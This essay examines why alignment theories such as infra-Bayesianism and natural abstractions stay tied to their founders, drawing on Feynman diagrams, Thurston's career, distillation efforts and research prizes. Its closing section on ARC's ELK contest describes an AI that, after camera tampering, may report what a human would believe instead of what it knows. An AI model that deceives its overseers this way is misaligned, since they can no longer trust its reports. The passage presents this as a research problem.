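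At the time, they named two main innovations: the extra constant, which makes updates agree with earlier plans, and the link to environments that an agent can act in and learn about. Kosoy has since given up most of the claim to the first. She says that the correct update rule already appears in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, by Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993). Their paper treats beliefs as rankings of actions and has no a-measures, but she considers the result equivalent. She now thinks the main novelty is the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, and what follows from it, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism.

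Hanany and Klibanoff list rules from the same 1993 paper among those that make agents break their plans. This is compatible with her claim of equivalence, because Gilboa and Schmeidler described a family of rules. Under these rules, an agent ranks two bets after an event by asking how it would have ranked them beforehand, with some fixed payoff on the branch it has now ruled out. If that payoff is the one the agent would really have received, it makes the same choice as in infra-Bayesianism.

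Hanany and Klibanoff criticise the special case of maximum-likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability, and updates those. In the urn, "not yellow" was most likely if there were no yellow balls, so the agent keeps only p = 2/3 and bets on black. This matches the plan only if yellow wins. For many credal sets, this rule coincides with the Dempster–Shafer rule, which *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* presents as one of the two most widely supported rules. The other is to update every distribution separately, as the agent did when it switched to red.

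Hanany and Klibanoff solve the problem without a-measures. Their agent keeps ordinary distributions but updates only some of them, which it chooses based on its plan. In the urn where yellow wins, it can update only the distributions in which black is at least as likely as red. Betting on black then guarantees at least 1/2, and betting on red guarantees no more than that, so the agent can keep to its plan. But it has to select its distributions again for each new choice problem. Appel and Kosoy's agent also has to remember what it planned, but it stores that in the constant.

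An economist who works on ambiguity would recognise the urn, but might not recognise infra-Bayesianism from its vocabulary. The 2020 sequence uses "crisp infradistribution" for what others call a "credal set", and "belief function" for a map from an agent's policies to sets of a-measures, although that term already had a different meaning in Dempster–Shafer theory. The people who could have learned the theory most easily were therefore among the least likely to realise that it was relevant to them. There are many such people; the index EconPapers counts 255 citations of Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper.

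The private vocabulary also makes useful results harder for newcomers to find. Kosoy has pointed out that a 2020 paper on zero-sum games by Tian and colleagues can be read as a performance guarantee for infra-Bayesian learners, but only someone fluent in both vocabularies would notice this, and very few people are. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an entry on the mathematics wiki nLab, relates infradistributions to credal sets in a single sentence and was last revised in May 2023.

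### A superseded introduction

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which the founders now recommend over their own 2020 sequence, uses "credal sets" for what the sequence called crisp infradistributions and "causal laws" for what it called belief functions. The agent in the 2020 sequence maximises its worst-case reward, while Gelb's minimises its worst-case loss. The two rules are equivalent, but a reader who moves between the texts has to reverse every inequality.

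Appel and Kosoy also changed some of the mathematics. They deleted the first definition in the main technical post after they found a better notion of distance between measures. While working out the theory, they changed their minds roughly three times about which pairs to add when completing a set.

Their treatment of predictors has also changed. Appel and Kosoy expressed Newcombian problems through ordinary environments by giving Murphy a list of them, each with a different prediction of the agent's policy built in. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it enters "Nirvana" and receives a very high or infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any environment whose prediction would turn out false. The agent therefore behaves as if it faced an accurate predictor.

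Infinite reward covers every problem of this type, but the mathematics is ugly, while a finite maximum reward makes the theory more elegant but covers fewer problems. Appel reports in a later note on Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction that the trick was once a "weird hack that happens to work" but now follows directly from the mathematics in its most elegant form.

Changes like these are normal in young mathematics, and most of them were probably improvements. But they make the theory take longer to learn than its difficulty alone would suggest, because a reader who learns one set of definitions may later have to replace it with another. The old sequence also contains some results that appear nowhere else, so anyone who wants the whole theory has to learn both sets. For a time, the surest way to find out which definitions were current was to ask Appel or Kosoy, so the changing notation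 contributed directly to the theory's dependence on its founders.

Even Kosoy has been unsure how much of the generality is necessary. She wrote that physicalism seemed to need infradistributions more general than credal sets, while her early work on learning algorithms pointed to a class narrower than credal sets. Gelb mostly uses credal sets in her five-part introduction and saves the more general objects for the last part, so a beginner can now study a useful portion of the theory without first learning about a-measures.

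### Feynman diagrams

Strange notation can spread. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, the historian David Kaiser (2005) describes a case from the late 1940s, when Richard Feynman's line drawings helped rescue quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of electromagnetic forces.

In QED, electrons repel each other by exchanging photons. To calculate how two electrons will scatter, a physicist has to add up a contribution for every way the exchange could happen. Each additional photon brings in a factor of about 1/137, so the simplest exchanges matter most. But even the first corrections were very hard to calculate. A student of Werner Heisenberg's who tried in the mid-1930s ended up with hundreds of terms, and many of the integrals came out infinite.

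Feynman drew each possibility as a diagram, with straight lines for electrons and wavy lines for photons. Every line and meeting point stands for a particular factor in an integral. The exchange of two photons, for example, has nine diagrams, and a physicist who draws and translates all nine won't lose a term.

Feynman's diagrams at first looked a lot like a founder-dependent framework, and they baffled his colleagues. He presented them in spring 1948 to 28 theorists at an inn in Pennsylvania, after Julian Schwinger had lectured for most of the day on a rival method. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting, and others asked what rules the diagrams followed. Hans Bethe, a leading expert on QED and Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell, repeatedly needed coaching. In 1950 a graduate student and two postdocs exchanged detailed letters because each had got a different answer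 to what should have been the same calculation.

Freeman Dyson changed that. After months of talking to Feynman and Schwinger, he published two papers that derived the diagrams from first principles and gave step-by-step rules for using them. Both appeared before Feynman's own papers on the subject. Dyson had also moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where J. Robert Oppenheimer increased the number of temporary posts for young theorists by 60% in 1948–49, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2020). Because a new building was late, Dyson and the other postdocs shared one large office that autumn, and he taught them the technique in person.

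The postdocs then took jobs elsewhere and trained students of their own. Between 1949 and 1954, 114 authors used the diagrams in *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Kaiser found that the Institute's postdocs, or people they had trained, submitted more than four fifths of the articles. More than 80% of the authors were still students or postdocs when they began using the diagrams, and most older physicists didn't take them up.

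Departments without a member of this network did not use the diagrams, even years after Dyson published his instructions. One of the Princeton postdocs, Fritz Rohrlich, had to advise a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody there could teach him the method. Soviet physicists could also read the papers, but they did not adopt the diagrams in large numbers until regular meetings with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s.

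### The spread as an epidemic

Kaiser later helped to quantify this history. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) modelled the spread of the diagrams as an infection. They counted users page by page in the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, then fitted several epidemiological models to the totals. In the simplest model, people start using the diagrams as soon as they pick up the idea. A second model adds a learning period. A third also includes sceptics and lets learners progress faster through further contact with users.

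For each model they estimated a reproductive number, the average number of new users that one user would produce over a career if nobody else knew the idea yet.

| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning period | 7 | 17 | 6 |
| Learning period | 23 | 105 | 56 |
| Learning period, sceptics and repeated contact | 15 | 65 | 25 |

An idea spreads if this number is above 1, and every estimate is well above that. The exact values are much less informative. They are large mainly because the models assume that people who learn the diagrams can pass them on for many years, and six or eight years of data cannot establish how many. The estimates also vary widely between models, from 17 to 105 for Japan.

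The third model fits the American data best, with learners progressing mostly through contact with existing users and only slowly by themselves. The rates for both kinds of learning lie close to the limits that Bettencourt and colleagues imposed, so the model supports the importance of contact but doesn't measure it precisely. The historical record is more persuasive, because Bettencourt and colleagues knew of only one case in all three countries in which physicists had learned the diagrams well enough from articles or textbooks alone.

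Feynman diagrams had powerful opponents. Oppenheimer blocked Dyson's efforts at the Institute for several weeks, until Bethe intervened. In Moscow, Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his famous seminar and told an interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. The diagrams still spread quickly in America, while Soviet physicists had to contend with both Landau's opposition and the Cold War.

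The diagrams spread even though their symbols were unfamiliar and they took a long time to learn. The second model estimates a learning period of three to four years in the United States. Its estimates for Japan and the Soviet Union are only five to eight months, but Bettencourt and colleagues thought these too short, since most of the authors were graduate students with a few years of training.

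### How much notation alone explains

The comparison between infra-Bayesianism and Feynman diagrams has limits. Feynman diagrams are famous because they succeeded, and nobody has collected the unusual notations that fell out of use with their inventors. American physics also had money and rapidly growing numbers of students after the war, which agent foundations has never had. A hundred new users would have been a modest share of American physicists, but agent foundations has fewer than a hundred researchers in total.

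Even so, the diagrams are strong evidence that difficult notation is not enough to keep a theory with its founder. The main difference is that young physicists could learn the diagrams in person from colleagues. Appel and Kosoy offered something similar in 2020, when they invited readers to go through the sequence together on a chat server and ask questions. But they had no equivalent of the Institute, where newcomers had paid positions, worked on joint calculations and then left to teach elsewhere.

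The diagrams were also useful sooner. Two of the Princeton postdocs, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, used them to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism as 1.001147 in standard units, which agreed closely with the latest experiments. Others later found mistakes in the algebra, but these affected only the fifth decimal place. The infra-Bayesian sequence gave sceptical readers no comparable number to check.

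Fewer than 20% of the articles used Feynman diagrams for precise calculations in QED, and more than half dealt with nuclear particles. The forces between those particles are so strong that complicated diagrams can't be neglected, and Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe calculations that used the diagrams there. Physicists still used them to picture collisions and to sort possible reactions quickly. Their students' homework often required only drawing the right diagrams. A beginner could therefore get some use out of a small part of the notation, which the 2020 sequence didn't make easy.

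Physicists also changed the notation a great deal as it spread. Students at Cornell drew their diagrams differently from students at Columbia or Chicago. A notation can evidently spread quickly while its conventions change, at least when users make the changes and have a teacher nearby to explain the local version. With infra-Bayesianism, the founders made most of the changes, and isolated readers had to keep up.

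In their work on natural abstractions, Wentworth and Lorell state their main results about natural latents using random variables and conditional independence, which anyone who has taken a good probability course has met. If unfamiliar notation were the main reason theories stay tied to their founders, outsiders should be extending Wentworth and Lorell's definitions far more often than those of infra-Bayesianism, but there is little sign of this.

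Notation probably explains why many casual readers gave up on the 2020 sequence, and may explain why economists who already knew half of the theory never noticed it. It explains much less of the lasting dependence on the founders, because difficult notation can spread when people are available to teach it and beginners can soon put it to use. Gelb's introduction should make the size of the effect clearer, because if the old notation was the main obstacle, more people should begin to publish new infra-Bayesian results within a few years of learning from her version.

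## Textbooks, courses and people who explain

Theories of agency may also stay tied to their founders because hardly anyone gets paid or promoted for explaining someone else's theory. Good explanations are therefore scarce, and few outsiders learn enough to contribute. Infra-Bayesianism, for example, was public for about five years before it had an introduction that its founders recommend over their own posts.

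### Research debt

Olah and Carter (2017) argue in *Research Debt* that when an author explains an idea badly, every reader has to do work that the author could have done once for all of them. They call this work interpretive labour, and they use "research debt" for the build-up of such work left undone. Often a few people also have a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has published, and an outsider can get it only by talking to them. In a founder-dependent framework, those people are the founder and perhaps a colleague or two.

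Olah and Carter also express this effort as a formula. If N researchers all follow one another's work, and each spends effort a on explaining their own ideas and effort b on understanding each colleague's, the effort per researcher grows roughly as a + bN. Extra effort on explaining lowers b, and the total saving grows with the number of readers. More than 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours.

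By the same formula, a founder with few readers has little reason to write an introduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good introduction takes 500 hours to write and saves each reader 50. It would need ten readers to save as much time as it took to write, and Kosoy's agenda has the equivalent of three people working on it full-time. A founder who counts only current readers will reasonably keep proving theorems, and the theory will be just as hard for the next reader to learn.

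Someone other than the founder could write the introduction, but Olah and Carter observed that people who want to do this work have no career path and few role models, and that colleagues don't regard it as a real research contribution. They also thought that one person writing a textbook could not polish every idea from scratch. Nor did they think less skilled writers could take over the job, because a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much understanding as the original discovery.

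Wentworth brought the argument to alignment in *Call For Distillers* (2022), where "distilling" means rewriting research so that others can learn it faster. After he had worked out the rough mathematics for one of his own posts on abstraction, he needed about two months to explain it, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good. He suggested two kinds of job. An independent distiller would choose any research that needed explaining, as Rob Miles does in his YouTube videos. An adjunct distiller would work alongside one researcher or team, as Mark Xu had done with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

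A distillation contest opened within three weeks of Wentworth's call, and MATS, the mentoring programme, added distillation to its activities. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* offered a six-week course in groups of three or four. Some of the resulting explanations were excellent, but many came from beginners who were writing mainly to learn. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* had warned that encouragement and money alone would produce mediocre work, because almost nobody knows how to reliably explain things well. Wentworth agreed that his call had missed the main bottleneck.

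A comment on *Another call for EA distillers* suggests that distillers are also scarce because good ones need much the same skills as good researchers, so most of them become researchers, which brings more status. This reduces the supply of textbooks, but it could help a founder-dependent theory if the people who explain it go on to work on it.

### A job explaining infra-Bayesianism

In March 2022 Demski advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism (*[Closed] Job Offering*). He wanted a good editor who could fully understand the mathematics, rewrite the theory from the ground up and help with a textbook and an exercise sheet. As an example of the problem, he said he had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but still couldn't confidently apply the ideas when they seemed relevant to his own work. Demski was close to an ideal reader,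 because he had co-written the main survey of embedded agency and thought the theory very promising.

Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the advertisement on to a chat server for category theorists, hoping they might spot flaws in the theory's abstractions. On the forum, one mathematician replied that it wasn't clear the theory was worth learning for someone who didn't already know what it was about, so the pay would matter. Another reader proposed a wiki, because a single writer would have to understand the whole theory before contributing anything. Someone later asked whether the offer had led to a hire who produced work, and was told "Yes" but not given a name.

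Other explanations soon appeared. An article on realizability and decision theory came out in May 2022. In September, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) presented the basic theory as a series of problems. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, thought people could get only so far by reading about the theory without applying it. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added proof sketches, definitions and commentary to his draft, and several people tested it, most prominently Viktoria Malyasova. A series of videos for beginners followed three weeks later.

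Some readers went well beyond asking what the theory was and did the exercises. One posted complete solutions to *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* on a blog. Another answered most of the problems in a comment and was pleased to see worst-case choice emerge at the end.

Lorxus's independent 28-page rewrite had a more mixed reception. One reader could follow neither it nor the original, and asked whether one could understand the theory without first learning topology and measure theory. Another wanted an explanation in the simplest possible words. Lorxus doubted that a simpler explanation was still worth writing, because the foundations had changed so much in the meantime. An explainer who doesn't work with the founders risks spending months on definitions that the founders are about to replace.

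### Gelb's introduction

Brittany Gelb had closer contact with the founders. MIRI commissioned her *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, and she continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. She may be the person Demski's offer led to, although she doesn't mention it in her acknowledgements. Kosoy commented on the first post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, and supplied mathematical examples.

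That post begins with a bet instead of a list of symbols. Omega, a very good predictor, will ask one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A player who bets wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian who assumes that his choice of answer can't affect the truth, thinks he has an even chance and accepts. But Omega can pick a question he will get wrong unless he would get both right, which happens only a quarter of the time. His expected result is 1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question and declines because betting loses money in the worst case.

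One reader called the post the best explanation of the subject they had seen, but challenged its claim that an agent can't hold a hypothesis more complex than itself. The reader imagined a learner that has to tell apart two functions on graphs. One gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are extremely hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart using one graph in which every point is connected to every other. For that graph, the first function gives the total number of points and the second gives 1. The reply was that this is true but such cases are rare outside contrived examples. This reader understood the post well enough to dispute it, while readers of the 2020 sequence had mostly asked what the words meant.

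The later parts of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* bring readers closer to current research. Part four gives them results they can extend, including an algorithm for finding a best policy over a limited number of steps and a collection of known guarantees about how well agents can learn.

### Whether readers became contributors

The record so far is thin. Parker, Garrod, Larsen and Malyasova are not credited on any of the 2025 outputs that Arb Research listed for Kosoy's agenda, and neither are CharlesRW and Lorxus, at least under those names. Gelb is credited, but for her explanation itself, and by then she was working in Kosoy's group. Marcus Ogren published his variant of infra-Bayesian physicalism in April 2025, before most of Gelb's sequence existed, so he must have learned the theory some other way.

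These gaps don't prove that explanation failed. Some of these people may have used infra-Bayesian ideas in work that Arb Research filed elsewhere, and Gelb's third part came out only in August 2025, leaving newcomers little time to learn the theory and prove something. But the exercises and videos had been available since 2022. If a lack of teaching material had been the main thing keeping many willing researchers out, a few of them should have published by 2025, but the agenda barely grew.

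The effect of the explanations is also hard to isolate. They appeared one at a time over three years while the founders were still revising the mathematics, and there is no similar theory that went unexplained to compare with.

### Critics who explain

The best outside explanations of natural abstractions came from critics. In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, after checking their understanding with Wentworth in person. They separated the claim that many kinds of mind learn similar abstractions from the claim that these abstractions consist of redundant information, meaning information that one can recover from many parts of a system. People had often confused the two. They then broke both claims down further, so that readers could see which parts a theorem supported.

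They also supplied missing proofs. Wentworth's telephone theorem, named after the party game, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. In the long run, any information about the first variable either survives perfectly or disappears. The proof starts by noting that the amount of this information can't rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, each variable passes on nearly all the information it still carries about the first. Wentworth had published only a sketch of the proof, and Chan and colleagues wrote out a full version about a year and a half later, along with a proof of a second theorem.

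Some of Wentworth's other claims did not hold up in the exchange. He told Chan and colleagues that one of his published proof sketches was incorrect and that the theorem itself might be false. A proof he had hoped would link the second theorem to abstractions had also failed, and he now thought there was an 80% chance that the result was wrong. They also objected when he described it as "basically proven" that small summaries capture everything relevant to distant events, because none of the theorems specified how small the summaries were.

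Their most basic objection was that redundancy depends on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. The position of either particle reveals which side the other is on, so this information is redundant. But a physicist can describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy can vanish. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which strongly favours some descriptions over others. Jenner and his co-authors weren't convinced that this excluded every description a physicist might reasonably use.

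Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, had studied the same work in 2022. He questioned Wentworth throughout a trip that airline trouble extended to about 36 hours. Among other things, he challenged Wentworth's argument that a market can be rational without maximising expected utility. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal in which she loses $1 and he gains $3, then another in which she gains $3 and he loses $1. If each of them vetoes any deal that costs them money, they both miss a guaranteed profit of $2. Soares pointed out that capable traders would accept both deals. He thought Wentworth accepted this point.

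Soares also found that a central theorem about redundant information applied only to infinitely many variables, but the world contains finitely many windows, trees or other things a mind might have concepts for. Another theorem assumed that a small summary of the data exists, which Soares thought was most of what needed explaining. Wentworth acknowledged that this was a big gap and thanked him for pointing it out. These critics didn't work for Wentworth, but together they did much of the error-checking that founder-dependent theories usually lack.

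They did less to bring in new researchers. One of the critique's authors later called it a very good summary but was less sure it had been useful, since people were discussing natural abstractions much less than before. The same author had felt that some junior researchers excited about the theory had too rosy a picture of its progress, and one aim of the critique was to correct it. A good critical explanation can therefore reduce the number of people who join. Lang did contribute to related research, and the online review's *Natural abstractions* entry names him as a co-author of Garrabrant's paper on factored space models.

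### Courses and fellowships

Lang worked on the critique as a MATS scholar in the winter 2022 cohort. Wentworth later stopped mentoring there. The author who looked back on the critique gave this as one reason for the declining interest, because junior researchers no longer met Wentworth's ideas through the programme. Even a mentoring programme that spreads a founder's ideas for years can depend on the founder's willingness to teach.

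A programme without a theory's founders has to find other teachers. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2025) describes an attempt to get people working on the hard part of alignment for up to five weeks. The programme drew 298 applicants, including senior engineers and researchers from Nvidia and Meta, and about half of all applicants had PhDs. The organiser badly underestimated the work of writing a research guide for each track. Even the more technical members of the team had to learn a lot of mathematics first, which delayed the start considerably. Next time, the organiser plans to begin with a reading list that includes Gelb's sequence and the infra-Bayesian exercises.

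Applying to a short programme takes little effort, so some of the 298 applicants may not become researchers. The applications still suggest that more people are curious about the subject than are able to teach it.

Iliad's conferences and Alex Altair's Dovetail fellowship introduce people to mathematical alignment research in general. Wentworth has praised Iliad as one of the few places where research is heading in the right direction. Such programmes can teach people enough to read a founder's work, but those people may then start their own frameworks. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of success for the existing theories. Better evidence would be former fellows publishing results in someone else's framework after their funding ended.

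### How Thurston emptied one field and filled another

The mathematician William Thurston saw both outcomes in his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers as pages divide a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces have foliations. Within a couple of years, he recalled in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), people began to leave the field. Mathematicians advised one another to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying foliations.

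*W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) notes that Thurston's 1976 paper, which supposedly ended work in the field, called for more of it, especially using the geometric methods of his predecessors, because his own constructions were hard to picture. Gaël Meigniez has since found unexpected results by returning to Thurston's ideas.

Thurston also blamed the formidable style of his papers, which assumed a background few readers shared. This is research debt. He also blamed his belief that mathematicians mainly wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and earn credit for their own theorems. Even a perfect textbook would not have fixed this second problem, because students would still have expected him to prove the best theorems before they could.

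Thurston took a different approach when he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He wrote notes for a graduate course and sent them to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the analysts understood quickly and the topologists needed the lecture. He concentrated on teaching the background and was slow to publish everything he could prove, which left theorems for others. By 1994 many mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and some had found new proofs of his main theorem. He thought he had avoided leaving behind "an unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners".

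This took years. Seminars spent three weeks working out the details of a single section of the notes, and few people tackled the harder parts until much later. Thurston also lost touch with some of the research, which he considered almost inevitable for anyone who really hands problems over to students.

One mathematician's memories can't establish a general rule. *As Thurston Says* criticises writers on mathematics education for drawing broad conclusions from isolated quotations of famous mathematicians, and examines the many ways Thurston's essay has been used. Thurston also changed his subject, his way of writing and his approach to credit at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change mattered.

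Still, Wentworth's experience suggests that leaving work for others is not enough. He skipped technical details in one post, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". In 2023 Chan and colleagues remarked that none had. Hundreds of mathematicians could build careers by filling the gaps Thurston left. Far fewer mathematicians read Wentworth, and proving a theorem from someone else's forum post would have done little for their careers.

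### Whether textbooks create a community

All this supports the sceptical view that textbooks follow a community and do not create one, which fits Kuhn's account. A reader of Demski's advertisement expected infra-Bayesianism to take decades to become widely known, even if it proved as important as Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which had existed since the 1980s but spread slowly. Olah and Carter's formula also supports this view, since an explanation is worth the effort only when enough people want to read it.

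Dyson's rules for Feynman diagrams came before the community that used them. They helped create that community because young physicists already wanted a way to do these calculations, and some could learn from Dyson in person. Thurston's notes likewise accompanied a course, and people studied them in seminars around the world. Both explanations came early and mattered a great deal, but their readers had jobs in the subject and colleagues to learn with.

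Infra-Bayesianism now has a written explanation, so poor teaching material can account for much of its slow start but less and less of its present dependence on Kosoy and Appel. Some readers already want more than an explanation. One commented on *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* to ask whether there was a list of open, tractable problems, and whether the founders planned to publish in a journal so that other researchers could cite the work.

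## Open problems that outsiders can take up

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, published in April 2023, contains a long list of open problems. It was partly a reply to Nate Soares, who had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding more of them to a programme doesn't help much. Kosoy thought her programme was an exception, with many "shovel-ready problems" that people could work on in parallel. She described more than fifteen research directions and divided many of them further. This gave outsiders plenty of problems to choose from, though publishing a problem doesn't always make it useful to them.

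### What makes a problem usable

An outsider can take up a problem most easily if it meets four conditions:

- The outsider can understand it without learning the whole framework.
- Someone other than the founder can check a solution.
- Partial progress counts for something.
- The outsider can publish the result where colleagues will value it.

A self-contained problem statement lets people find out in an afternoon whether the problem suits them. If only the founder can judge a solution, every new contributor adds to the founder's workload, and error-checking still depends on one person. Partial progress matters because most attempts at hard problems fail, and few people will risk a year on a problem that may leave them with nothing to show for it. Publication matters most to academics, who need papers to get jobs.

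### Three problems compared

One of Kosoy's problems concerns traps, which are actions an agent can't undo. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each leads to a state it can never leave. One state is good and the other is bad, but the agent doesn't know which button leads to which. It can't find out by experiment, because its first attempt is final. The best it can do is follow the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward given the agent's initial beliefs.

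In environments with traps, finding the optimal policy is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Kosoy asks, "is it NP-easy?", meaning whether a fast method for all those problems would also be enough to find the policy. If the task is harder still, good approximations are less likely to exist. Complexity theorists can work on this question and check each other's proofs without knowing any infra-Bayesianism. An answer for a restricted class of environments would be progress, and a computer science conference might publish it. The main gap is that the question leaves some details to the solver, such as how far ahead the agent plans, and the answer may depend on them.

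Wentworth and Lorell's problem concerns two kinds of natural latent, both of which account for whatever two observations have in common. With a stochastic natural latent, either observation alone tells you as much about the latent as both do together, but the latent may still be partly random. With a deterministic one, either observation fixes the latent's value. In practice these conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, "there also exists a deterministic natural latent" with a comparable error. Anyone who knows some information theory can understand the problem after reading a few definitions. A proof for binary variables, or one with a very loose bound on the error, would be partial progress.

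MIRI's problem of logical uncertainty is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements one hasn't yet worked out. It is the easiest of the three problems to explain, but it is much harder to say what would count as a solution. Garrabrant and colleagues had to propose their own standard, the market test behind logical induction. Any logician can check that their algorithm meets this standard, but can't check whether they chose the right one.

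Kosoy objects that logical induction guarantees good beliefs but not that an agent will achieve its goals, and that it gives no useful rate at which the beliefs improve. It also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, while she wants an agent that chooses which programs to run and uses the results to improve its own way of learning. In the grain-of-truth problem, Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, so neither ever finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved a version of it with idealised devices called reflective oracles, but Kosoy objects that their solution needs every agent to use the same oracle, as if someone had designed them all to be compatible.

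| Condition | Kosoy: planning with traps | Wentworth and Lorell: two kinds of latent | MIRI: logical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable without the framework | Yes | Yes, with a few definitions | Yes |
| Outsiders can check a solution | Yes | Yes | Only against an agreed standard |
| Partial progress counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishable | Yes, in computer science | Probably, as information theory | Yes |

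Other problems on Kosoy's list would score worse. One is to develop infra-Bayesian logic, but she notes that its semantics "are not fully defined", so a newcomer would have to help finish the definitions before proving much. Another concerns an agent that gets a reward only after typing a secret password of n binary digits. It finds out whether an attempt is right only after entering all n digits, and a wrong password sends it back to the start. The agent needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to find the password, although the whole environment takes only about n bits to describe, so having little information to learn doesn't guarantee a short learning time. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random noise that no agent could be expected to infer. Someone then has to define which kinds of ignorance should count against an agent, and a proof alone can't show that the definition is a good one.

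Outsiders had already worked on some of the more usable problems without realising it. Kosoy later added notes to her list saying that Ronca and De Giacomo had already used another name for what she called a "unifilar MDP", and that Foster and colleagues had made significant progress on another direction before she knew of their work. Both problems belong to the ordinary theory of reinforcement learning, so people can solve them without having heard of Kosoy. Such work helps her agenda, but it doesn't show that others have adopted her framework. People would have to adopt the framework to solve a problem that requires infra-Bayesianism, but fewer outsiders can attempt one.

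### The ALTER prize

Kosoy used a prize to test whether outsiders would work on her problems. On 18 September 2022, she announced that ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, would award $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. Contestants could choose from eight topics, including infra-Bayesian physicalism, infra-Bayesian logic and reinforcement learning with traps. They could enter alone or as a team by submitting a forum post or a preprint, and could also publish the work in an academic venue. ALTER excluded anyone it employed or supported.

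An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was hard to prove or an unexpected new definition with "an array of natural properties". Kosoy listed some of the main theorems and definitions that she and Appel had produced as examples of results that would have qualified when new. She would choose three finalists, and each judge would score every finalist from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 16. If nobody reached 12, ALTER would not award the prize.

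Kosoy held the contest mainly to hire researchers who would continue the work. She promised no mentorship and saw that as an advantage, because it would identify people who could work with little guidance. She did expect to comment on well-written proposals, and she and Appel often answered questions on a chat server.

ALTER received one submission, which it judged insufficient for the prize. One reader had praised the long deadline, and another had written that they were "far from good enough" to contribute anything meaningful.

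Several features of the prize may have discouraged entrants. A winning entry had to be about as good as the founders' best work, and a useful partial result would earn nothing. With a hypothetical one-in-ten chance of winning, six months' work would bring an expected $5,000. Kosoy hoped contestants would use her 2023 overview, but she published it seven months after the announcement, when they had less than six months left. Gelb's introduction didn't exist yet. Some problems in the theory of traps required little of the framework, but people who could solve them probably had their own research to do and may never have heard of the contest.

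The result is weak evidence about how many people could contribute to the agenda, because it counts only those who could do major work without much help and were willing to risk being paid nothing. Still, one entry in a year shows that money and a published list of topics were not enough to attract many contributors.

### A contest with 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also works on heuristic arguments, ran a very different contest in early 2022. It was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it knows. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky (2022) illustrated the problem with an AI that operates the defences of a vault containing a diamond. People want to train the AI to tell them truthfully whether a robber has taken the diamond.

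A robber might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The AI could answer questions by translating what it knows into human terms, or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the same answers when the camera can be trusted, so training on those cases can't determine which one the AI learns. After undetectable tampering, only the first method gives the true answer, but people would reward the answer that looked right to them.

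The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for partial progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposed training strategy could earn $5,000 if it survived all the counterexamples ARC had already listed, so that ARC would need a new one to defeat it. A promising new idea could earn up to $50,000. ARC offered to comment on rough outlines and told people to "Ask dumb questions!" It wanted to pay people for understanding the problem well enough to start contributing, even if ARC had already considered their ideas.

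The Alignment Research Center received 30 proposals from 25 people in an early round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end, it had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The main prizes averaged about $7,800, and more than a quarter of all proposals won money.

Karnofsky's proposals would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. He had never written machine-learning code or read through a textbook on the subject, and he estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours in total. Few people could have learned infra-Bayesianism in that time, let alone proved a new theorem in it.

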